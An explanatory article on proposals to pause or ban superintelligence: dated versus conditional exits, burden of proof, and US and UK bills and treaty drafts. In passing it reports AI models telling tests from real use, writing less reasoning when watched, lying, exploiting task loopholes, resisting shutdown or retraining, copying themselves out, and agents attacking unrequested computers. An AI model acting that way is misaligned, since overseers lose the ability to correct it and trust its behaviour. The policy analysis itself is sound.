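# Pausing superintelligence until it can be made safe: dates, conditions and the risk of a permanent ban

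## What would be paused, and why anyone proposes it

Superintelligence is hypothetical artificial intelligence (AI) that would greatly outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Several leading AI companies have said they intend to build it. Some scientists, campaigners and legislators want that work to stop, at least until people know how to keep such a system safe. A pause, or moratorium, is a halt designed so that it can end. A permanent ban never ends, either by design or because nobody ever meets the conditions for lifting it.

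### Superintelligence, narrow AI and today's models

The usual definition of superintelligence comes from the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, an October 2025 petition with more than 71,000 signatures. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, defines it in almost the same way, as AI "substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks".

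Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who want the United States to outlaw superintelligence, set a much lower threshold for it than the petition does. In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, they include any system that matches or exceeds human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", any system that someone could easily modify to do so, and any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Their definition therefore covers a machine that only equals people at a wide range of work, which the petition's does not. Researchers usually call such a machine artificial general intelligence, or AGI, and Scher and colleagues expect it to arrive before superintelligence.

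A narrow AI system, by contrast, works in one domain, such as chess or protein folding, and remains narrow however well it performs there. Computers have beaten people at certain specialised tasks for decades, as TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* points out, and hardly anyone proposes to ban such systems.

Today's best-known systems, such as OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude, are somewhere in between. They are general-purpose AI, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. Their abilities are uneven. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues described systems that answered expert-level questions in mathematics and science but struggled to count the objects in a picture. Such details quickly go out of date, but some unevenness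 has lasted. In December, Mowshowitz (2026) judged in *AI #197*, a weekly digest of AI news, that OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, had become more intelligent but less useful in many ways.

The proposed pause targets general models partly because, given how companies make them, developers do not know what a more powerful one will be able to do. A developer training a protein-folding program, by contrast, knows roughly what to expect. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explains that developers do not build a general model's abilities one by one. They train a single very large predictor on a huge amount of data, and the abilities emerge from that. He tracks progress by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next fragment of text (lower is better). As the logarithm of perplexity fell from about 0.99 to below 0.8, OpenAI's models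 went from fluent conversation to what he calls transformative capabilities in cybersecurity and mathematics, and he stresses that nobody could have predicted those abilities from the number. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, he expects more abilities to appear between 0.7 and 0.68 and says that OpenAI does not know what they will be.

The other part concerns what a system could do if it went wrong. Scher and colleagues accept that people could use advanced AI for terrible things, including cyberattacks, new biological weapons and police-state surveillance, but they think humanity would probably survive those. They are more afraid of a system that stops being a passive tool and becomes capable enough to disempower humanity for good. Disempowering humanity takes planning and acting across many fields at once, which a narrow system cannot do.

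Supporters of a halt add that people could still have most of the benefits. In a press release for the petition, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, Hardin (2026) recommends controllable tools that solve specific problems in health, energy and education. Scher and colleagues would also let people keep using existing general models. Sanders and Casar would allow less, since they combine their ban with a pause on all "advanced AI development" until a new federal agency has rules in place. Under any of these proposals, a regulator would have to decide when a broad set of improvements had become too much, which is difficult because general models improve gradually.

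### Why a mistake might be impossible to correct

Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue what people intend. A misaligned system pursues something else, and may do so very competently. Developers cannot write the right goal directly into a model, because an automated training process sets its billions or trillions of internal numbers, called weights, and nobody knows how to adjust them by hand to produce a chosen goal.

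Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a system, whatever its goals. This definition follows the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025). It can happen without an AI seizing power. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that AI could cause enough disruption for people to lose control even if no machine gains it.

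Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside a model, to explain why it behaves as it does. Researchers can sometimes identify patterns in the weights that correspond to particular inputs or outputs, but they don't understand most of the model's inner workings. Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI, wrote in Persuasion in June 2026 that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, estimates that people understand about three percent of them.

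The relationship between alignment and control is disputed. According to *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a system perfectly aligned with its developer would stay controllable, and sufficient safety measures might keep even a misaligned one under control, though researchers disagree about whether any measures could suffice for a highly capable system. OpenAI's leaders doubt the first claim. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports their view that even a system designed to follow human intentions could be hard to control once it far exceeded human understanding. The two positions may be closer than they look. If "perfectly aligned" includes a willingness to be stopped and corrected, control follows almost by definition. But people who cannot understand what a system is doing may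 not know when to stop it or what to ask of it.

Engineers usually make a new technology safe by watching it fail and repairing it. To do this, they have to notice the failure, stop the machine and change it. The basic worry about superintelligence is that a system more capable than its overseers could prevent any of these steps. It might behave well only during tests. Bengio and colleagues report that models can increasingly tell tests apart from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release. A system might also resist being shut down or retrained, or copy itself to computers its developers do not run. Scher and colleagues expect the hardest alignment problems to appear only at levels of capability where humanity could not recover from a failure. If they are right, a halt has to come before there is clear proof of danger.

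This is an extrapolation, and its supporters rely on evidence from much weaker systems. Scher and colleagues point out that users can still craft inputs that get round a model's safeguards, and that models lie to users and exploit loopholes in their tasks despite their developers' best efforts. Supporters argue that if companies cannot fix these problems, they are unlikely to solve harder ones in time. That is a fair reason to doubt current methods, but it does not establish how a superintelligent system would behave, since a system could be able to escape control without being inclined to.

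Amodei (2026) rejects this conclusion in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He argues that the size of the risk depends on how carefully people train a model, how well they can see inside it and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. He thinks the right choices can make the danger very small. No superintelligent system exists to test either view. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38 percent of respondents at leading AI conferences gave at least a 10 percent chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. Scher and colleagues regard even 10 percent as unacceptable, and note that the nuclear industry takes stringent precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely.

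### What a pause could act on

When the 2025 petition appeared, the policy analyst Dean Ball and others objected that it gave no details of how a moratorium would work, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. A moratorium could apply at several stages: when a company assembles a large computer, trains a model on it, refines the model, or puts it to use. It could also cover research into better methods, which runs alongside these stages.

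Computing power is the easiest of these to find. Miotti notes that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all of the most advanced AI chips, with machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds, and that the data centres which house them draw as much power as small cities and show up on satellite images. Scher and colleagues would have governments locate existing chips, track new ones and forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside monitored sites. (The H100 is an Nvidia chip for AI work; 16 of them cost roughly $500,000 in 2025.)

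The same draft treaty limits training runs by the total number of arithmetic operations they use, in units called FLOP:

| Size of a new training run | Treatment under the draft by Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |

These limits are low enough to make it illegal to train a model comparable to DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, from scratch with the roughly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP it took. Scher and colleagues set them low out of caution, because nobody knows how much computation a dangerous system would need.

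A cap on computation also loosens over time, because better algorithms produce a more capable model from the same number of operations. Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict some research as well, but compliance would be harder to check, since inspectors would have to rely more on interviews and whistleblowers than on power bills. Pachocki would instead set limits on the model itself, using perplexity and other measurements. He concedes that laboratories' perplexity figures are hard to compare and that the measure misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

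Deployment is the last stage, and a developer can finish a model and decline to release it, as Anthropic did in April 2026 when it withheld its Mythos model from wide release because it was skilled at cyberattacks. But the company can still use an unreleased model privately, including to build the next one. If AI systems could design their own successors without human help, known as recursive self-improvement, their capabilities might grow faster than anyone could check them. Amodei therefore proposes a possible waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a powerful new model to develop a more advanced one, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

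### Who could impose it

A company can pause its own work at once, but its rivals need not follow. OpenAI and Anthropic both delayed some training in 2026. A state can bind every company in its territory, but Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the nearest Chinese company might catch up only about six months into an American pause. They expected the next competitor to need perhaps a couple of years if the United States and China stopped together without enforcing the halt elsewhere. They therefore propose a coalition, led by the two countries, that would put pressure on everyone else, with sanctions if necessary. They admit that the political will for this does not exist. Miotti thinks the opportunity for an enforceable pause may also pass, because better algorithms and more efficient chips could make a superintelligence project too small for inspectors to detect.

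Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable. He fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, and he does not want to give up AI's benefits. He still wants the industry to slow down.

### The position in late 2026

No company had demonstrated superintelligence by early December 2026, and *Страх от загуба на контрол*, a Bulgarian news report of 30 November, describes full recursive self-improvement as still out of reach. Existing systems are nonetheless very capable. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had found a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reported the claim as unverified. A little later, Mowshowitz treated it as proved in *AI #196* and wrote that Anthropic had since cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000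 in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. InfoCom, drawing on TechCrunch, links OpenAI's September halt in training to a series of security incidents. In one, an agent, which is an AI system that carries out long tasks on its own, reached a public chatbot service during a training task. By the end of November Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, was writing that superintelligence "is arriving", and OpenAI's leaders had said that they would rather never build it than surrender human control of the future. Casar responded to Amodei's call for a slower pace by demanding a ban. Democrats take over both houses of Congress in January 2027, Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, and Sanders plans to reintroduce the bill then.

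Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed the 2025 petition, says it is a proposal to require adequate safety measures, not a ban. That distinction holds only if someone can eventually supply those measures. Roman Yampolskiy, another computer scientist, observed in 2024 that a pause becomes permanent if the required safety capabilities prove impossible. What should end a pause on superintelligence, and what follows if that never happens?

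## Pauses that end on a date and pauses that end on a condition

In June 2024 the podcaster Lex Fridman asked Yampolskiy whether he wanted to pause AI development for six months or halt it completely. "The condition would be not time, but capabilities," Yampolskiy replied, according to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*. Developers would have to wait until people could do things such as explain, predict and control an AI system. If those things turned out to be impossible, as Yampolskiy expects, the pause would become a permanent ban. If achieving them is an engineering problem, as Fridman saw it, developers could resume once engineers had solved it.

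### What the rule commits its supporters to

Yampolskiy proposes that nobody may build superintelligence until people have demonstrated every required safety capability. If they never do, the prohibition never ends. Someone can support this rule without wanting a permanent ban, but they have to be willing to live under one.

People who disagree about whether anyone could control a superintelligence can support the same conditional pause without first settling who is right. Yampolskiy compares controlling one indefinitely to building a perpetual motion machine, so he expects the pause to work as a ban, while an optimist expects a delay.

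People may never find out whether these safety capabilities are possible, though, because even decades of failure to demonstrate one would not show that it is impossible. Yampolskiy mentions success and impossibility, but not the case in which the capabilities are possible and nobody demonstrates them. That could happen if funding ran out, or if the people judging the evidence asked for more than safety requires. The pause itself could also prevent a demonstration, because a government that banned dangerous research might ban some of the safety research needed to end the pause. Yampolskiy says on the Lex Fridman Podcast that safety research is hard to separate from research that makes AI more powerful, because a system whose workings people can explain is also easier to improve.

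A pause without an end date might not last forever in practice. Yampolskiy shares Miotti's worry that superintelligence projects could become too small to police. If that happened, the pause would end whether or not anyone had made AI safe.

### What starts a pause and what ends it

The phrase "capability-triggered pause" can mean a pause that begins when an AI system shows a dangerous ability, such as breaking into secure computers. It can also mean a pause that ends when people show that they can keep such a system safe. A politician who promises to stop AI "when it becomes dangerous" has given a condition for starting a pause but hasn't specified when work could restart.

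Amodei has suggested two rules under which a specific event would trigger a pause. The first is a waiting period for powerful new models, and Anthropic has promised to try a short version. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes the company's promise that, for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research on making future models more capable. The second rule appears in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), a response from the AI Futures Project, an AI forecasting group. It would block the training or release of models that pass certain capability thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security", so the pause would end when safety had improved enough.

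| | Ends after a fixed period | Ends when someone meets a condition |
|---|---|---|
| **Starts now** | The Future of Life Institute's letter of March 2023: at least six months | The institute's 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence*: until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and control, and strong public support |
| **Starts when an AI system shows a specified ability** | Anthropic's trial: 14 days for each model that advances the frontier | Amodei's capability thresholds: until safety and security improve enough |

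The proposals in the bottom row hold back one model at a time, while those in the top row would stop every developer from going past a certain point. Yampolskiy's rule belongs in the top right-hand cell with the petition, but it would let developers proceed once they had the safety capabilities, whereas the petition would also require the public's agreement. A public that disliked superintelligence for reasons other than safety could keep withholding its agreement.

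Some exit conditions are not directly about safety capabilities. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, a blog post on a 2023 debate among people who all thought AI dangerous, describes a "regulatory pause" that would last only until governments had set up an agency to monitor new models. The end of the pause that Sanders and Casar propose alongside their ban also depends on a new agency having rules in place. Governments could set up such an agency long before anyone knows how to control a superintelligence.

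A good argument for waiting for a trigger is that researchers learn more about safety when they have more advanced systems to study, so a limited delay is worth most just before AI becomes dangerous. Astral Codex Ten calls a pause timed this way a "surgical pause" and suggests that its length should depend on how far behind rivals are. If China were two years behind, the West could stop for slightly less than two years. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan recommend that the United States prepare now, with policies that would do little harm if the risks proved overblown, and slow automated AI research only if serious risks appear.

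But someone has to recognise the moment, and Astral Codex Ten concedes that people might not know when they are on the verge of dangerous AI, or how large their lead is. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) urges governments to act now instead of waiting for another warning shot. That advice makes most sense if the first unmistakable sign of danger might also be the last, as Scher and colleagues fear.

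### The six-month letter of 2023

The best-known proposal for a time-based pause is the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter with more than 31,000 signatures. The institute called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all key developers. If the companies did not act quickly, it wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

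Laboratories and independent experts would spend the pause writing shared safety protocols, strict enough to make any system that followed them "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Developers would also work with policymakers on new regulators, tracking of large computers and liability for harm, among other measures. Nine days after the letter, Future of Life Institute staff conceded in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that these governance measures would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". They mainly hoped that companies racing each other would stop and coordinate, and that the pause would help build political will for the governance measures.

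The companies did not pause. When the six months ended, the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) listed congressional hearings, emergency meetings at the White House and a stronger draft of the European Union's AI law. Gary Marcus, a psychologist who had signed the letter, pointed out, however, that no new laws had passed. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, complained that the companies acknowledged a potential need to pause but would not say when or how they might slow down.

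Nobody stopped, so the episode doesn't show what laboratories would have done with six months. If they had all complied, the minimum period would have ended in September 2023, and by the institute's own estimate the governance work would still have been unfinished. Developers could then have resumed training under much the same rules as before.

The institute never said exactly what would end the pause. "At least six months" is only a minimum. Elsewhere the letter comes closer to an exit condition, saying that developers should build powerful systems only once people are confident that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable. That principle does not fit well with a pause measured in months, because no one can set a date by which people will be confident. In its 2025 petition the institute dropped the six months and kept a version of the principle.

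Astral Codex Ten reports that the organisers of the 2023 debate could not find a single participant to argue for a fixed six-month pause, although many had signed the letter. Most people thought the companies would need more than six months to prepare for their next big training run, so the pause might not have delayed them. Another objection was that chips would keep improving during the pause. When it ended, companies could make one large jump instead of several smaller steps that would have given them a chance to find faults along the way. People call this a compute overhang. It is a fair objection to any pause that ends abruptly, and a conditional pause could also do so, after many more years of better chips.

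### Buying "an extra year or two"

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that pausing made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have used the time well. Models could not yet act coherently on their own or deceive people to any significant degree. He writes that studying them to learn about alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By September 2026 he had changed his mind about slowing down. AI was helping to build its successors, and over the summer a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computers nobody had asked them to attack. He now argued that current models had become extremely valuable for safety research. If a slowdown gave developers "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability, and they used it to advance alignment, they could greatly reduce the risk.

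He wants developers to take enough time to make each model safe and outside evaluators to confirm that they have, but he is not asking anyone to stop training models. His reasoning is still based on time, since he names an amount of time and expects it to make a large difference. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* notes that he includes a full pause as the highest of four possible levels of coordination with China. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the essay within 48 hours. A day later Donald Trump called fear of AI a "hoax".

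Miotti argues in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that slowing down, as Amodei proposes, would "do nothing to mitigate the extinction threat", and that governments should prohibit superintelligence worldwide. Häggström makes the same point by comparing the situation to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog, somewhere near the edge of the Grand Canyon. In this analogy, Amodei would slow to 50 km/h, but the driver needs to stop. After reading about the 14-day trial, Häggström changed the reduced speed from 50 to 85 km/h.

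An extra two years would do some good. It would give people longer to find out where the danger begins, and Miotti longer to win the ban he wants. But the time helps only if people find a solution before it runs out, and Amodei and his critics disagree mainly about whether they would. Lifland doubts that anyone is within a year or two of knowing, with high confidence, how to align a superintelligent system, even with AI speeding up the research, and thinks it will take many years.

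The length of a pause can differ from the delay it causes. Lifland and his colleagues modelled a waiting period of 60 to 90 days for every improved model from January 2027. It delayed the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. A waiting period kept at 14 days throughout would delay them by about two and four weeks respectively. When they modelled a six-week delay to a single large training run, with other research continuing, dangerous capabilities arrived only two or three days later, though they suspect this is a slight underestimate. These figures are highly uncertain, but they suggest that stopping one activity for a year or two would not be enough to gain an extra year or two.

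### The best case for each rule

When a pause ends on a date, everyone can tell when it is over without a panel of experts. Governments that disagree about alignment could agree to stop for a year without settling the argument, and each would know the limit of what it was giving up. The Future of Life Institute used this limit to answer the worry about foreign rivals, saying that six months was too short for anyone to catch up. A date also protects people from a ban that continues only because nobody gets round to lifting it.

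It is clear when the pause ends, but people may still argue about whether anyone is observing it. They would argue even more about a slowdown. As The New Indian Express points out, a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where an AI is answering questions about recipes.

The 2025 petition, which sets two conditions and no date, has collected more signatures than the 2023 letter, although a date seems easier to agree on and the letter did attract people with very different aims. But signing a petition takes little effort, and a government might be far more hesitant than a member of the public to give up a technology indefinitely.

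The best argument for ending a pause on a condition is that it ties the pause to the reason for it. People who stop because they cannot control a system have the same reason to stay stopped until they can. A condition also gives companies a stronger incentive to work on safety. During a pause of fixed length, a company can buy chips, plan its next model and wait, but under a conditional pause it can lawfully resume only by solving the safety problem or paying someone else to. If the problem is solved in four months, a conditional pause could be shorter than the one requested in 2023.

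If a pause ends on a condition, someone has to decide whether the condition has been met, and that decision would be worth a great deal of money. Nora Belrose, who argued against a pause in the 2023 debate, predicted that lifting a pause would become a culture-war issue with little connection to the state of safety research. She also expected countries outside the pause to in effect set a deadline for it, since political pressure to resume would grow as they caught up.

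The second worry may be smaller than it looks. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese developers about six or seven months behind American ones, and estimates that the gap would be 13 or 14 months if they could not copy American work so closely. When American companies slow down, Chinese companies have less to copy, so they may slow down too. One country could therefore keep up a pause alone for longer, but not indefinitely.

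Lifland wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate an international slowdown, to prevent dangerous systems until people know with high confidence how to build them safely. If the talks fail and China seems determined to race regardless, he would let American developers resume, as slowly as they could without losing. His pause could therefore end before anyone knows how to build such systems safely. Lawmakers could also combine a condition with a date, for example by ending a conditional pause on a set date even if the condition has not been met.

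### Who has to prove what

Suppose that a pause has lasted six months and scientists are evenly split on whether superintelligence would be safe. Under a six-month halt, training resumes, but under the rule in the 2025 petition the halt continues, because half of the scientists are not a broad consensus. The same evidence leads to different outcomes because the two rules set different defaults for when people cannot agree.

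The default also determines who must persuade others. When a pause has an end date, those who want more time must win a new agreement before it expires, whereas when a pause lasts until a condition is met, those who want to resume must show that it has been met. One holdout may be enough to defeat either group, whether a government that refuses to extend the pause or a judge who refuses to accept that the condition has been met. Whoever drafts the rule can therefore settle many later disputes in advance, perhaps without anyone noticing.

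Yampolskiy puts the burden of proof on the developers. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he compares them with carmakers and drug companies, who must show that a product is safe before they sell it. He complains that AI companies can release what they like, while he has to explain how their systems will kill everyone. He wants them either to prove that people can control superintelligent machines indefinitely or to agree that building them is a very bad idea. Fridman replies that the technology is in its very early days and regulation is lagging behind.

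An episode from 2026 illustrates Yampolskiy's complaint. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026), safety testers found that OpenAI's Astra model could tell about half the time that it was being tested, and that it wrote down less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading. The testers told OpenAI they could not determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it. A rule like the one for medicines would have kept the model off the market because of that uncertainty.

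The comparison with medicines is also awkward for Yampolskiy. Astral Codex Ten argues that American drugs are mostly safe and effective because the approval process is so demanding, but that hundreds of thousands of people die from unnecessary delays. Regulators who put the burden of proof on the maker will tend to block good things along with bad ones. Yampolskiy accepts this because he thinks a mistake with superintelligence could not be undone, so he asks for complete safety, indefinitely. Carmakers and drug companies bear the burden of proof too, but they do not have to meet that standard.

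In his November essay, Amodei says that if Anthropic ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, "we would stop". He would have developers continue until they conclude that safety is impossible, whereas Yampolskiy would have them wait until someone shows that it is possible. They therefore disagree about what developers should do while the question is open, which may be for a very long time.

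Combining a start trigger with an exit condition shifts the burden of proof during development. Development continues until a model crosses the threshold, and critics have to show that it is dangerous up to that point, after which the developer has to show that it is safe. This could suit people who find both defaults too extreme, but it relies heavily on the threshold, and the burden may never shift if a model can hide its abilities during a test.

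A pause that ends on a condition needs somebody with the authority to say that the condition has been met. Yampolskiy did not name anyone in his exchange with Fridman, and the short text of the 2025 petition does not specify who would measure scientific consensus or public support. If a law left the same gap, the halt could continue even after developers had evidence that the condition was met, because nobody would have the authority to accept it.

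## What current bills and treaty drafts say about ending a ban

Several proposals would halt superintelligence, and their wording determines who could end a halt and when. None is in force. The *Statement on Superintelligence* is a petition, and no government has adopted the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted. In the United States, Sanders has introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, with Casar as his partner in the House of Representatives, and another to stop the construction of AI data centres. In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced an Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill in September 2026. Miotti's group, ControlAI, drafted it.

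Backers of these proposals mostly agree about the danger but differ widely on how a ban should end. The petition and the treaty would keep the halt until superintelligence is safe to build. Sanders's data centre bill would keep it until Congress passes a list of laws, only some of which concern safety. The British draft and the American ban on superintelligence include no conditions for ending the ban.

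### Halts that last until superintelligence is safe

The 2025 petition is a single sentence that sets two minimum conditions for lifting a ban. Hardin reports that its signatories want a prohibition "not lifted before" there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". A government could keep the ban after both conditions were met without departing from the text.

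To meet the scientific condition, scientists would have to agree on the prediction that developers *will* build superintelligence safely. This is less demanding than Yampolskiy's condition in one way, since scientists might agree on theoretical grounds before anyone had demonstrated anything. It is more demanding in another, since a laboratory could demonstrate every safety capability he wants and scientists could still doubt that a company in a hurry would use them.

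The petition's loose wording probably helped it attract people who want different things. Yoshua Bengio, the AI scientist, wants to "safely advance toward superintelligence", with researchers working out how to design systems that are fundamentally incapable of harming people, whether through misalignment or misuse. The actor Stephen Fry calls superintelligence "a frontier too far", and the historian Yuval Noah Harari calls it completely unnecessary. Bengio seems to want a delay while this research is done, but Fry and Harari give reasons that would still apply if the research succeeded. A legislator turning the petition into law would have to choose between these positions.

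In a poll that the Future of Life Institute released with the petition, 64 percent of Americans agreed that nobody should develop superintelligence until there is scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable. The figure deserves some caution because the institute was campaigning for this position. It also covers only the scientific condition and gives little indication of how anyone would measure public support.

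Scher and colleagues put their exit condition in the title of their draft, with the word "premature": they want to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence. They would postpone it until people have developed and implemented "proper mitigation efforts", which they think could take decades. Elsewhere they say the halt should last as long as it takes "to solve critical alignment challenges", and in their summary, until AI development can proceed without several risks, including misuse by malicious actors and geopolitical instability.

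These are different exit conditions. If researchers found a reliable way to make a superintelligent system do whatever its owner wanted, they would have solved alignment, at least in the narrow sense, but a terrorist or a dictator could still own such a system. Developers could then resume if the condition is solving alignment, but if it is removing all the risks in the summary, they would have to wait, perhaps much longer, for answers to problems that are as much political as technical. The narrower reading is more plausible because misalignment is the main motive for the proposal. Even so, "critical alignment challenges" is not yet specific enough to test whether a laboratory has solved them.

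An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. Scher and colleagues want only a few parties to have a say in changing the agreement, so that it can adapt quickly to events. The parties could also change the limits on training after the agreement took effect, so the halt could end gradually. The council might raise the ceiling on new training runs from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP, see how developers used the extra computing power, and raise it again, without declaring that superintelligence was safe. A 2023 draft treaty also proposed a global cap on computing power. Under any such cap, someone has to decide when to raise it and on what evidence.

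One drawback of giving this decision to a small council is that the two governments judging whether the danger had passed would also be leading the race, and each could gain a great deal from resuming. If both had to agree, either could refuse to end the halt for reasons unrelated to safety, such as having fallen behind in chips. But a larger council would have more members who could refuse, and a halt would be unlikely to survive if the United States or China stopped supporting it, whatever the rules were.

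### Bans with no exit condition

Sen. Bernie Sanders announced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence on 3 September 2026. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, he introduced the Senate bill, S. 5493, on 23 September, and Casar introduced its House counterpart, H.R. 10538, a day later. Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders introduces bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) mistakenly reported that Sanders had introduced the bill on 3 September. His office's press release, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, refers to "forthcoming legislation", and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted that the full text was not yet out.

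Sanders and Casar changed their definition of superintelligence between the summary they issued on 3 September and their announcement of the finished bill. The summary included any system that matched human performance across a broad range of tasks. The announcement, as reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, refers to an AI that "exceeds" human performance "across most domains", or that could destroy or disempower humanity. Matching people at a wide range of work would therefore no longer be enough for a system to count as superintelligence. The new threshold is closer to the petition's but still lower.

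The bill would also ban some less capable systems. HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年* describes a prohibition on any system that shows warning signs of superintelligence, including evading shutdown commands, carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks, helping to design nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, and recursive self-improvement. A developer might be able to keep such a system by removing its dangerous capabilities, a process the new federal department would supervise. The sponsors' summary gives the department no power to approve superintelligence itself, and the department would supervise the destruction of any that someone built.

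The sponsors' own arguments for the ban sound more conditional. Sanders wants to stop the creation of systems that "humanity cannot fully control", and Casar wants to ban AI "too powerful to control". Neither description would fit a superintelligent system that engineers had shown they could control, but the ban would still apply because the system would exceed human performance across most domains. The sponsors have in effect written into the definition their belief that any system this capable would be uncontrollable. They may well be right, but nobody could prove them wrong through the bill's procedures.

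Some supporters of these proposals don't seem to want a permanent ban. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who thinks superintelligence could go "either extremely right or extremely wrong". Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, said a ban would be a positive change "for the foreseeable future". They may expect a later Congress to repeal the ban if the science improves, or they may think a ban with no provision for ending it is better than none.

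The British draft, ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, sets a maximum sentence of life imprisonment, compared with 20 years in the American bill. It defines superintelligence as any AI system that can seriously damage national security because it can neutralise, circumvent or subvert the government, armed forces, intelligence services or police. The definition makes no comparison with human intelligence. Developing, deploying or operating such a system would be a crime, and so would recklessly risking its development.

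Under section 7 of the draft, people who do this intentionally could not defend themselves by showing that they meant to produce benefits, or that they were working under voluntary codes of practice or industry commitments intended to reduce the risk. A company's own safety policy, however good, would therefore be no defence. The draft sets no binding safety standard, but section 7 rules out only voluntary safety arrangements as a defence, so it would not prevent Parliament from setting such a standard later and allowing companies that met it to proceed.

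Section 8 also limits the credit a developer can get for making superintelligence safe. In deciding whether a developer had been reckless, a court would consider extra precautions only if they were designed to prevent superintelligence from being developed, not if they were designed to manage its risks. A laboratory that had found a working method of control, which is the condition in Yampolskiy's rule, would get no credit for it in that decision, though the judge could consider it in sentencing.

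If people had proved that they could control a system, its developer could argue that it was unable to subvert the authorities and so was not superintelligence under the legal definition. A prosecutor would reply that the system still had the dangerous abilities, even if someone was restraining them. The definition depends on what a system "can" do, and it is hard to predict which reading a court would accept, so few companies would want to risk the penalties by testing it.

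The draft could also slow the research that might justify repealing it. It makes automated AI research a crime, with the same penalties as developing superintelligence. The definition covers AI systems that test or validate other AI systems with enough independence from people, and makes no exception for safety work. Researchers could still study alignment themselves, or use AI to study it if a person approved the goals and methods at each important stage. But if progress on alignment depended on large numbers of AI systems working with little supervision, that work would be illegal in Britain. ControlAI presumably accepts this to prevent recursive self-improvement.

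Ministers could add to the list of restricted abilities and research goals, with Parliament's approval, but could not suspend the ban itself. The draft has no clause under which the ban expires or Parliament reviews it. The government would also have to seek a treaty banning superintelligence worldwide. ControlAI's list of what that treaty should contain includes inspections and ways to pressure countries that stay out, but no way to end it.

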